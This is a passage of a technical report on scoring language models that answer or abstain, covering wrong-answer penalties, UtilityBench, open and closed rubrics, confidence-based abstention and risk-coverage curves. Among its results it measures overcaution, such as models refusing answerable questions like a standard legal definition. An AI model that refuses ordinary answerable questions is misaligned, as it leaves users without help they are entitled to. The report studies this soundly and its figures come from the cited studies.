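If language models never abstain, the penalty doesn't affect their ranking, because each model's number of wrong answers follows from its number of correct ones. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, found the same for exams with simulated students. They compared deductions of zero, a quarter point and a full point, adjusting the pass mark to match, and the same students passed under all three.

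Penalties have an effect when people leave questions blank, and that decision depends on more than knowledge. Suppose two students each have a 60% chance of being right on each of 20 questions, where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. The student who answers them all can expect 12 − 8 = 4 points, while a more cautious student who leaves them all blank gets 0. Pink and colleagues warn that penalties can add such differences through willingness to take risks and skill at taking tests.

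*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares elimination testing with negative marking in real exams. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong, so they can get credit for partial knowledge. They left fewer blanks than under negative marking. In one exam where men and women had left different numbers of blanks under negative marking, elimination testing significantly reduced the difference. This gives some support to the concern about risk-taking, though a difference in blanks doesn't by itself show that the men and women knew equally much.

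This influence is a flaw in an exam meant to measure knowledge, but evaluators of language models partly want to measure it, because a model's tendency to guess or abstain affects its users. However, it also means that a low penalised score doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge or answers too readily.

### Different costs for different questions

A single penalty treats a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose as equally harmful. UtilityBench, by Lei and colleagues, gives each of its 15,000 questions its own cost L, as described earlier. The table gives the full payoffs, where R is the cost of refusing a question that has an answer.

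| Response | Question has an answer | Question should be refused |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −R | +1 |

The threshold given earlier for R = 2 comes from comparing p − L(1 − p) with −R. In general, answering a question that has an answer is the better choice when:

p ≥ (L − R) ÷ (1 + L)

Penalizing refusals therefore has the same effect on these questions as lowering the penalty for errors. For example, the threshold with L = 8 and R = 2 is the same as under the simple rule with L = 2.

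Lei and colleagues set the penalties for wrong answers by having language models compare questions. They formed 18,750 groups of four questions and asked the models to imagine an ordinary adult relying on the answer to each. The models then picked the question in each group where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Two models judged each group, and others were added if the two disagreed. A statistical model combined the choices into a single scale. The researchers set the median penalty at 2, which gave penalties from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12.

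The evaluation covered 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The prompt told them to refuse if they lacked information or confidence. The main score, UtilityAUC, starts with every response replaced by a refusal, then restores the model's own responses step by step, answers before refusals. It is the average payoff across these steps, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

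GPT-5.6 Sol answered the largest share of answerable questions correctly, 75.0%, but its UtilityAUC of 0.730 ranked only 14th. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.823, although it answered only 61.7% of those questions correctly. The published rates imply the following outcomes per 100 questions.

| Outcome | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30.9 | 37.5 |
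| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Needless refusal | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| Warranted refusal | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Answer to a question it should have refused | 4.1 | 18.8 |

One question asked for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands, but didn't give enough information to choose. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended propranolol and lost 14.56 points, while Gemini refused and earned 1. GPT-5.6 Sol would need more than 15 correct answers to make up the difference. But Gemini also refused to say when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition that GPT-5.6 Sol gave correctly.

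Reasoning raised accuracy but reduced warranted refusals, and it didn't reliably improve UtilityAUC. The table gives each model's results, using the highest reasoning setting for GPT-5.6 Luna. The second and third columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Warranted refusals | UtilityAUC without reasoning | UtilityAUC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
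| GPT-5.6 Luna | +15.3 | −16.0 | 0.699 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +18.1 | −17.2 | 0.727 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +7.3 | −8.5 | 0.768 | 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | +13.2 | −24.5 | 0.748 | 0.691 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly gained overall, and it got nearly all of that gain from the lowest level of reasoning.

### How much UtilityBench depends on its assumptions

The costs come from language models, so Lei and colleagues compared them with human judgement. Twenty-five master's and doctoral students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking, so the two groups broadly agree on which errors are worse. Several of the models that judged the questions were also among the 20 tested, but they rated questions rather than responses, which limits any bias towards their own answers.

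The sizes of the costs have much weaker support than their order. The scale depends on how consistently the judges considered one error worse than another, not on how much worse it is. If every judge agreed that losing £11 was worse than losing £10, the method would assign the first loss a far higher cost. The researchers also chose the median of 2, based on findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Those findings concern people's own choices about money, so they provide little evidence of the harm from a wrong medical or legal answer.

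The mix of questions matters even more, because models should refuse half of them. If the penalty for every error were the average 5.12 points, GPT-5.6 Sol would do better than Gemini on the answerable half and much worse on the other half. If each model behaved the same way but fewer than about 9% of the questions required a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol would have the higher average payoff. Gemini's lead is therefore good evidence that it is better at refusing such questions, but it doesn't show that Gemini would be more useful to people whose questions nearly always have answers.

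The mix also changes the best decision on each question. The threshold formula assumes that the model knows the question has an answer. If the probability of that is a, and p is the chance of a correct answer if there is one, comparing the expected payoffs gives:

p ≥ 1/a − (1 + R) ÷ (1 + L)

At the median cost of 2, with R = 2, the required chance is 0% if the question certainly has an answer, 25% if a is 80%, and 100% if a is 50%. A model that can't identify which questions have answers should therefore refuse nearly all median-cost questions on UtilityBench, but answer many of them in a setting where most questions have answers.

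R = 2 equals the median penalty for an error, so for half of the questions a needless refusal is penalized at least as heavily as a wrong answer. If such a question has an answer, even a hopeless guess scores no worse than refusing, which restores the incentive to guess that penalties are meant to remove.

Lei and colleagues justify R, the penalty for a refusal, on the grounds that an unresolved question has to be passed to customer support or another system. When they recalculated the scores with R between 0 and 64, the ranking changed little from 0.5 to 4, more at 8, and substantially from 16. Cautious models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash did best when R was low, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose as R increased. The published ranking therefore depends little on the exact choice of R = 2, but a company where each refusal takes up scarce staff time should recalculate the scores with its own value.

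## Telling the model how it will be scored

An evaluator can deduct points for wrong answers without telling the model. The model then behaves as it would with any user, and the score measures how well its default behaviour suits that penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, the score also depends on whether the model adjusts, by guessing when wrong answers lose no points and abstaining more as the penalty grows.

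Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the model can tell how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions. A closed-rubric question omits this information. For the net score, they suggest telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For ordinary accuracy, they suggest telling it that only fully correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

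Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on the penalty L, so the model has to be told what L is. A model with 60% confidence in an answer should give it when L = 0 and abstain when L = 9.

### An experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether each kind of rubric would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which version they tested.

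The mitigation is a consistency check. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. A model that makes up a date will often make up a different one the next time, so the check should stop many guesses.

In the closed-rubric runs, the models received only the questions. In the open-rubric runs, the researchers added a line to each question that offered 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty (L) of 1, 3 or 9. At L = 0, the added line was an instruction never to abstain. The table gives the scores at the two lowest penalties, without and then with the mitigation.

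| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the mitigation lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject it. The share of wrong answers, which is accuracy minus the net score, shows what that developer would give up. The following closed-rubric figures are accurate to a point or two.

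| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct answers lost | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 10 points | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 7 points | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 13 points | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 3 points | 0.3 |

Above the break-even penalty (the crossover from the previous section), the mitigation improves the score even if the model isn't told about the penalty. An evaluator who only wants to reward this method could therefore keep the rubric closed and deduct a point for each error.

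With an open rubric, the mitigation raised every model's score at all four penalties, including L = 0, where the score is plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the mitigation. The L = 0 result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they changed the method there. The model had to answer, so when its two responses disagreed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 at L = 0 therefore shows that a second attempt helps, not that abstaining does. They justify the change by arguing that a method can only adapt to a stated penalty.

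Stating the rubric also raised scores by itself. At L = 1 without the mitigation, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly more than the consistency check did with a closed rubric. At L = 0, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, because Opus had been declining about a third of the questions. Grok 4 led Opus by 12 points in accuracy with a closed rubric but by only 3 when both had to guess, so most of the original gap came from willingness to answer rather than knowledge. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so even the smaller gap is not a careful comparison of the two models.

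The models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose. Yet at L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the mitigation, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though the prompt set the credit for abstaining at 75%. Faulty reference answers may explain part of the shortfall at L = 9, where each one can subtract nine points, but they are too rare to explain much of it at L = 3.

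### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini under an open rubric

The comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini from the start of this report also changes when the prompt asks for a best guess. The next table shows both runs at L = 0.

| Model | Rubric | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Open | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
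| o4-mini | Open | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini goes from 4.6 points behind to 1.6 points ahead, and both differences are statistically significant. Its low accuracy with the closed rubric therefore came from its abstentions.

With the open rubric, GPT-5-mini answered an extra 61.7% of the questions but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra ones were right, so abstaining on those questions had been the better choice at almost any penalty for wrong answers.

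### Whether models act on their own confidence

A model can make a bad decision because its confidence estimate is poor or because it fails to act on a good one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried to separate these causes by asking ten models for an answer or the word ABSTAIN, along with a numerical confidence. The prompt gave the payoffs, with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer, but not how confident a model should be to answer at each penalty. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

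The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. Wang and colleagues then calculated the score each model would have earned if it had answered only when its stated confidence was high enough. The table shows some results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided each score by 1 + L, so a score is roughly the negative of the share of questions answered wrongly, and declining every question still earns 0.

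| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score achieved | Score from following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

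Following their stated confidence would have raised all ten models' scores, by between 0.31 and 0.69. Wang and colleagues interpret this as models failing to act on their own uncertainty estimates. That failure is real, but the last column shows that the models' confidence was also too high to be a safe guide at these penalties, since none of the ten would have reached zero. GPT-5-nano would have come closest, mainly because it would have stopped answering. Its confidence averaged 51%, and a penalty of 10 requires 91%.

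The share of decisions that fit the stated confidence is a poor measure on its own, because a model that claims 100% confidence in everything and answers everything is perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most consistent decisions of the ten models but had one of the lowest scores after correction.

Following their stated confidence would have helped models less on easier questions. On GPQA Diamond, averaged over all penalties, it would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.366 to 0.386, and GPT-5-nano's from 0.156 to 0.264. Ignoring stated confidence therefore lowers scores most where a model gets most of its answers wrong.

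It is unclear why the penalty did not affect these models when it affected the four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Most of Wang and colleagues' models were smaller, and their questions often needed reasoning rather than recall. Kalai and colleagues also offered credit for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues deducted points for errors and told the model to "provide your best answer", which may have discouraged it from abstaining. Wang and colleagues used only 128 questions per penalty from Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, but that is enough to detect the widespread abstention that a penalty of 100 warrants.

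### Which prompts helped

Wang and colleagues added an instruction telling models to use their confidence and to write ABSTAIN when they were not confident enough, but the models' abstention rates barely changed.

Zong and colleagues had more success with the prompt described earlier. They removed its three parts (the request for a confidence level, the payoffs and the principles) one at a time and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA. Their summary score is higher when the model withholds more wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

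| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| No payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| No confidence level | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| No principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

The model answered more questions and got more of them wrong when the prompt left out the payoffs or the principles. It declined three-quarters of the questions, including many it would have got right, when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence level. The full prompt had the best summary score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, compared with versions that left out the principles or both the principles and the credit for abstaining.

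A better result doesn't mean that the model used the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, and the next table compares GPT-5 mini's behaviour with the minimum chance of being right that justifies answering under each set.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Required chance | Would-be errors withheld | Would-be correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
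| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have stopped nearly all answers, but it had no visible effect. Raising the credit for abstaining to 40 had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of its correct answers when it should have given none. The model seems to respond to a large reward for abstaining rather than to the threshold the payoffs imply. This suggests two prompts with the same threshold can produce different behaviour. Kalai and colleagues saw similar results from both wordings, but only in a small test.

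An operator who can see a model's confidence may not need the model to decide when to abstain. At 56% coverage, filtering GPT-5 mini's answers by its stated confidence gave a selective risk of 32%, compared with 36% when the full prompt left the choice to the model. For Llama 3 8B, however, the prompt gave the lower risk, at 52% compared with 57% for the filter.

### Training a model to follow a stated target

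Training can make a model respond to a stated accuracy target when prompting alone does not. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on prompts that state what share of its answers the user wants to be right, from 0 to 0.9. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the trained model made about the same number of errors at every target.

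He and colleagues trace the failure to a common training method called GRPO. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, which this step leaves unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so they also become +1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect. The penalty's size matters only when the sampled responses include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

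They solve this by subtracting the average without dividing, so that the penalty of 9 gives +5 and −5. Very high targets would then dominate training, so they gradually scale down the rewards for those targets, by a factor that leaves the best decision unchanged. Across eight benchmarks, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% at a target of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%. Models trained in other ways barely changed. The new model still missed the 0.9 target by about nine points on average, so a user could rely on it to become more careful when given a higher target, but not to reach that target.

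### Users rarely state a penalty

The main objection to open rubrics is that they test a situation that rarely occurs. People ask a chatbot when a painter was born without saying how much a wrong date would matter. A model could adjust well to stated penalties and still guess whenever the prompt leaves them out.

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are more realistic. They add that a closed test with suitable penalties for each context could measure whether a model recognises for itself that an invented weight limit for a lift is worse than an invented acronym, which an open test can't. But the evaluator would have to set those penalties. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. If the evaluator sets the wrong penalties, an overconfident or overcautious model can outscore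 one that expresses its uncertainty appropriately.

Their other argument concerns incentives. Students guess in exams and admit ignorance elsewhere because they know when they are being tested. Models trained and selected on closed accuracy tests aren't given that information, so they answer every question as if it were on an exam. If benchmark instructions stated openly that a best guess was wanted, a developer could build a model that guesses on request and is otherwise cautious, without the model losing its place on the leaderboard.

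GPT-5-mini shows that this is possible, since it abstained on 63% of the questions by default and on almost none when told to guess. But although an open rubric removes a reason to guess in ordinary use, it doesn't give the model a reason to abstain. Grok 4, for example, gained more than the other three models from a stated penalty of 1, yet with no stated penalty it answered 96% of the questions and got nearly half of them wrong. Training on stated targets could widen this difference, because a model may learn to be careful only when a target is stated.

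The ability is still useful when users don't mention penalties, because the company that deploys a model can state one in its system prompt. The realistic test is then an open test that uses the same penalty and wording.

### Running both tests

The closed test comes first and takes only one run. The evaluator asks each question without mentioning scoring, grades the responses and calculates the score at each penalty from the same counts. The open test takes a separate run for each penalty because the prompt changes. Testing four penalties therefore takes five runs, including the closed one. This can be expensive with reasoning models. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779, though that included sampling every answer twice and running the consistency checks.

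The open run at L = 0 gives the best estimate of what the model knows because it removes most abstentions. Its score is also the ceiling for the other runs, since a model that withheld exactly its wrong answers would earn that score at every penalty. For Grok 4, the ceiling is 0.49, and at L = 1 its closed score is 0.02 and its open score is 0.22. Stating the penalty therefore recovered 20 of the 47 points between its default behaviour and perfect decisions about when to abstain. Gemini 3 Pro recovered only 3 of 28 points, but its open score of 0.46 was more than twice Grok 4's. A model whose default behaviour already suits the penalty needs little adjustment, so the evaluator should report the scores as well as the gains.

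Coverage and selective risk at each penalty show how the model adjusted. Both should fall as the penalty rises. If coverage falls while selective risk stays the same, the model is declining questions regardless of whether its answers would be wrong, and that alone can raise a negative score towards zero. If neither changes, the run is worth repeating with the penalty rewritten as a credit for abstaining, since GPT-5 mini responded to a change in one but not the other.

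If a chatbot's users won't state a penalty, the closed result should carry more weight than how the model does when told the stakes. The open result matters more if the operator will set the stakes in the prompt. When a model does well only in the open test, the operator can try adding the rubric to the model's standing instructions and rerunning the closed questions with them.

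## Drawing the risk-coverage curve and measuring its area

If a system attaches a confidence score to every answer, an evaluator can measure its performance at any confidence threshold from a single run, because changing the threshold changes only which answers the system releases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each possible coverage.

To draw the risk-coverage curve, the evaluator collects an answer and a score for every question, grades the answers and sorts them from the highest score to the lowest. The evaluator then accepts the answers one at a time in that order and recalculates risk and coverage after each. The table shows these calculations for ten invented answers.

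| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | Wrong | 30% | 33.3% (1/3) |
| 4 | 92% | Right | 40% | 25.0% (1/4) |
| 5 | 90% | Right | 50% | 20.0% (1/5) |
| 6 | 85% | Right | 60% | 16.7% (1/6) |
| 7 | 80% | Wrong | 70% | 28.6% (2/7) |
| 8 | 70% | Right | 80% | 25.0% (2/8) |
| 9 | 60% | Wrong | 90% | 33.3% (3/9) |
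| 10 | 40% | Wrong | 100% | 40.0% (4/10) |

The last two columns give the coordinates of each point on the curve. The curve always ends at the overall error rate, here 40%. It jumps most at low coverage, where each answer is a large share of those accepted.

### Where confidence scores come from

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the score can be the probability of the chosen option relative to the others, as in *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026). For free text, the evaluator can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) computes this score as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

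The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, usually from 0 to 100, or sample several answers and measure how well they agree. Semantic entropy, a common sampling method, groups answers with the same meaning and treats a spread over many groups as low confidence. Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. This requires graded answers and access to those activations.

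The choice of confidence method often depends on token use and API access. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that stated confidence used 1.7 times as many tokens as a plain answer, and measuring agreement between four samples used 4 times as many. Many commercial APIs return neither token probabilities nor activations, which leaves only these two methods.

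### Why a badly calibrated model can have a good curve

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The risk-coverage curve doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would change the model's calibration but not its curve. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and gives every one a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

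*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) gives a real example of the two properties diverging. It compares an image classifier with an ensemble that averages that classifier's probabilities with those of a second one. The ensemble's confidence was further from its accuracy, with an average gap of 3.4 percentage points against 2.5 for the single classifier. But the ensemble ranked its errors better, and its area under the risk-coverage curve was about half as large (0.0022 against 0.0045, where lower is better). It made no errors until coverage reached 72.8%, while the single classifier made its first at 18.3%. This last comparison is fragile because one confident mistake can move the point where errors begin.

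Recalibration therefore has little effect on the curve. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) used isotonic regression to cut the calibration error from 0.325 to 0.164, but the area only fell from 0.079 to 0.076. Isotonic regression can merge different scores into ties but can't reverse their order, so the small change probably came from ties.

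### The area and the weight of each error

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all the steps. If R_k is the selective risk after accepting k answers, then:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) ÷ N

The ten answers have an AURC of 0.222. If the scores were uninformative, the expected risk would equal the overall error rate at every coverage, giving an expected AURC of 0.400. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this case as its baseline. A perfect ranking, with all four errors last, would give 0.113.

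AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the scores. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) tested Mistral 7B on 500 maths problems, and the model got only 8.5% right. Its AURC was about 0.88 with each of four scores.

The formula also gives each error a weight that depends on its rank. An error at rank r is among the accepted answers at every step from r to N, and at step k it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Its total contribution to the area is:

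(1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N) ÷ N = (H_N − H_(r−1)) ÷ N

Here H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and H_0 is 0. With ten answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and one at rank 10 adds 0.010. The errors in the table, at ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10, add 0.143, 0.048, 0.021 and 0.010, which sum to 0.222.

On a large test, the most confident tenth of the answers carries about a third of the total weight, and the least confident half carries about 15%. Penalising confident errors heavily makes sense, because a threshold can remove them only by removing most of the other answers too. But Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that the order among the most confident answers often means little. On a 100-question test, swapping a right and a wrong answer at ranks 1 and 2 changes the area by 0.01, which is 50 times the effect of the same swap at ranks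 50 and 51.

### Why published areas are hard to compare

Tied scores are a common problem because models tend to output only a few round numbers as confidence scores. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Sorting can't separate tied answers, so a script that doesn't handle ties leaves them in file order. If all ten answers in the example had the same score, the area could range from 0.113 to 0.738 depending on their order.

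*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) handles ties by calculating the expected selective risk when tied answers are ordered randomly, which would give 0.400 for the ten tied answers. Cochran approximates this expected risk by averaging over 50 random orders. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) uses a second score to break ties between vote counts, so its areas measure the two scores together.

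Ties also leave gaps between the points of a curve, and how an evaluator fills those gaps can reverse a ranking. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on accepted answers against the share of answers rejected, so a larger area is better. The table shows their averages for Qwen3-32B over four classification tests, with each score's rank in brackets.

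| Confidence score | Straight lines between points | Steps between points |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence, asking for two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Stated confidence, average of four samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

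Part of the inflation comes from a convention that sets accuracy to 100% when the system rejects everything. Suppose 80% of the answers tie for the top score, and 80% of those are right. A straight line then shows accuracy rising from 80% to 100% as coverage falls from 80% to zero. But no threshold can split the tied group, and a random part of it would still be only about 80% right. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing the curve in steps, which avoids this error. Ordering tied answers randomly also avoids it, and an operator could do the same in practice by releasing a random part of the group.

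Papers also measure the area over different ranges. Selective risk is undefined when the system accepts nothing, so the average above starts at one accepted answer. Joining the ten points with straight lines and measuring the area from 10% to 100% coverage gives 0.202 instead of 0.222. Albzour and Lam also divide by the width of the range, which would give 0.224. These differences almost disappear on tests with thousands of questions.

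Leaving out a large part of the curve matters more. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses only the points that thresholds produce, so if half of the answers share the top score, its curve has no point below 50% coverage. Cochran tried to reproduce a study that hadn't stated its range, so calculated each area twice. The two signals were a yes-or-no flag for whether a model's sampled answers kept converging at every step of its reasoning, and a measure of how much those answers still varied at the last step. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the last-step signal was better over the full curve (0.126 against 0.131), but the flag was better when the area stopped at 73.7% coverage (0.110 against 0.119).

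Pooling answers from separate tests can also change the AURC. Albzour and Lam split their images into five parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the others. The single classifier's AURC averaged 0.0045 over the five parts, but was 0.0072 when they sorted all the answers together, because each part had its own calibration and the scores were not on the same scale. The ensemble's AURC hardly changed (0.0022 averaged, 0.0020 pooled), so pooling increased its advantage from about 50% to about 70%. The same problem can arise when an evaluator merges several benchmarks into one ranking.

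Finally, papers can differ in what they count as an error. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counts an abstention as a success if the question called for one, so its AURC doesn't measure the risk among released answers alone.

### Estimating the area from a limited test

A benchmark is a sample of the questions a system could face. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) study how well the area from a sample estimates the area over the whole population. They derive the same rank weights and show that the usual estimate is generally biased but converges on the true value. Their proof gives an error of the order √(ln(n) ÷ n) for n questions, although the abstract states a faster rate. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 therefore reduces the error by a factor of about seven.

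They compared the usual estimate with a version that replaces the harmonic numbers with a logarithm, so that an error at rank r adds ln((N + 1) ÷ r) ÷ N. They also tested SELE, an earlier approximation whose weights fall linearly from the top rank to the bottom. The table applies each formula to the ten answers.

| Estimate | Error at rank 1 adds | Error at rank 10 adds | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
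| Average over all steps | 0.293 | 0.010 | 0.222 |
| Logarithmic weights | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.205 |
| SELE | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.150 |
| Twice SELE | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.300 |

The paper that introduced SELE claimed that twice SELE is an upper bound on AURC. Zhou and colleagues disprove this with an example of five answers in which only the most confident is wrong, so that AURC is 0.457 but twice SELE is 0.400.

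The experiments divided test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared the area estimated from each batch with the area for the full set. The usual estimate and the logarithmic version both approached the full-set area as batches grew, while SELE tended to stay too low and twice SELE too high. The full-set area is itself an estimate, since it came from the usual formula, but the full sets were much larger than the batches.

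An evaluator can therefore use the plain average instead of a special estimator. Most later work does this, including *ShiftGuard* and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the rank weights as a training reward. A language model gains the weight for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one, so its most confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. The method ranks answers within each training batch because ranking the whole dataset at every step would be too slow.

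### Putting an interval on the area

Convergence doesn't show how uncertain one result is, especially on a small test. On 100 questions, a single error at rank 1 adds 0.052 to the area, even if the real mistake is in the reference answer. A bootstrap interval gives an idea of this uncertainty:

1. Draw N questions at random from the N in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
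2. Sort the drawn answers by score and calculate the AURC.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

For example, one draw from the ten answers might contain ranks 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 10. The errors are then in positions 3, 4, 7, 9 and 10, and the area is 0.331 instead of 0.222. Two copies of the same question tie, but they are both right or both wrong, so their order doesn't matter. Different questions with tied scores still need a tie rule in every draw, and Cochran redraws the random order each time.

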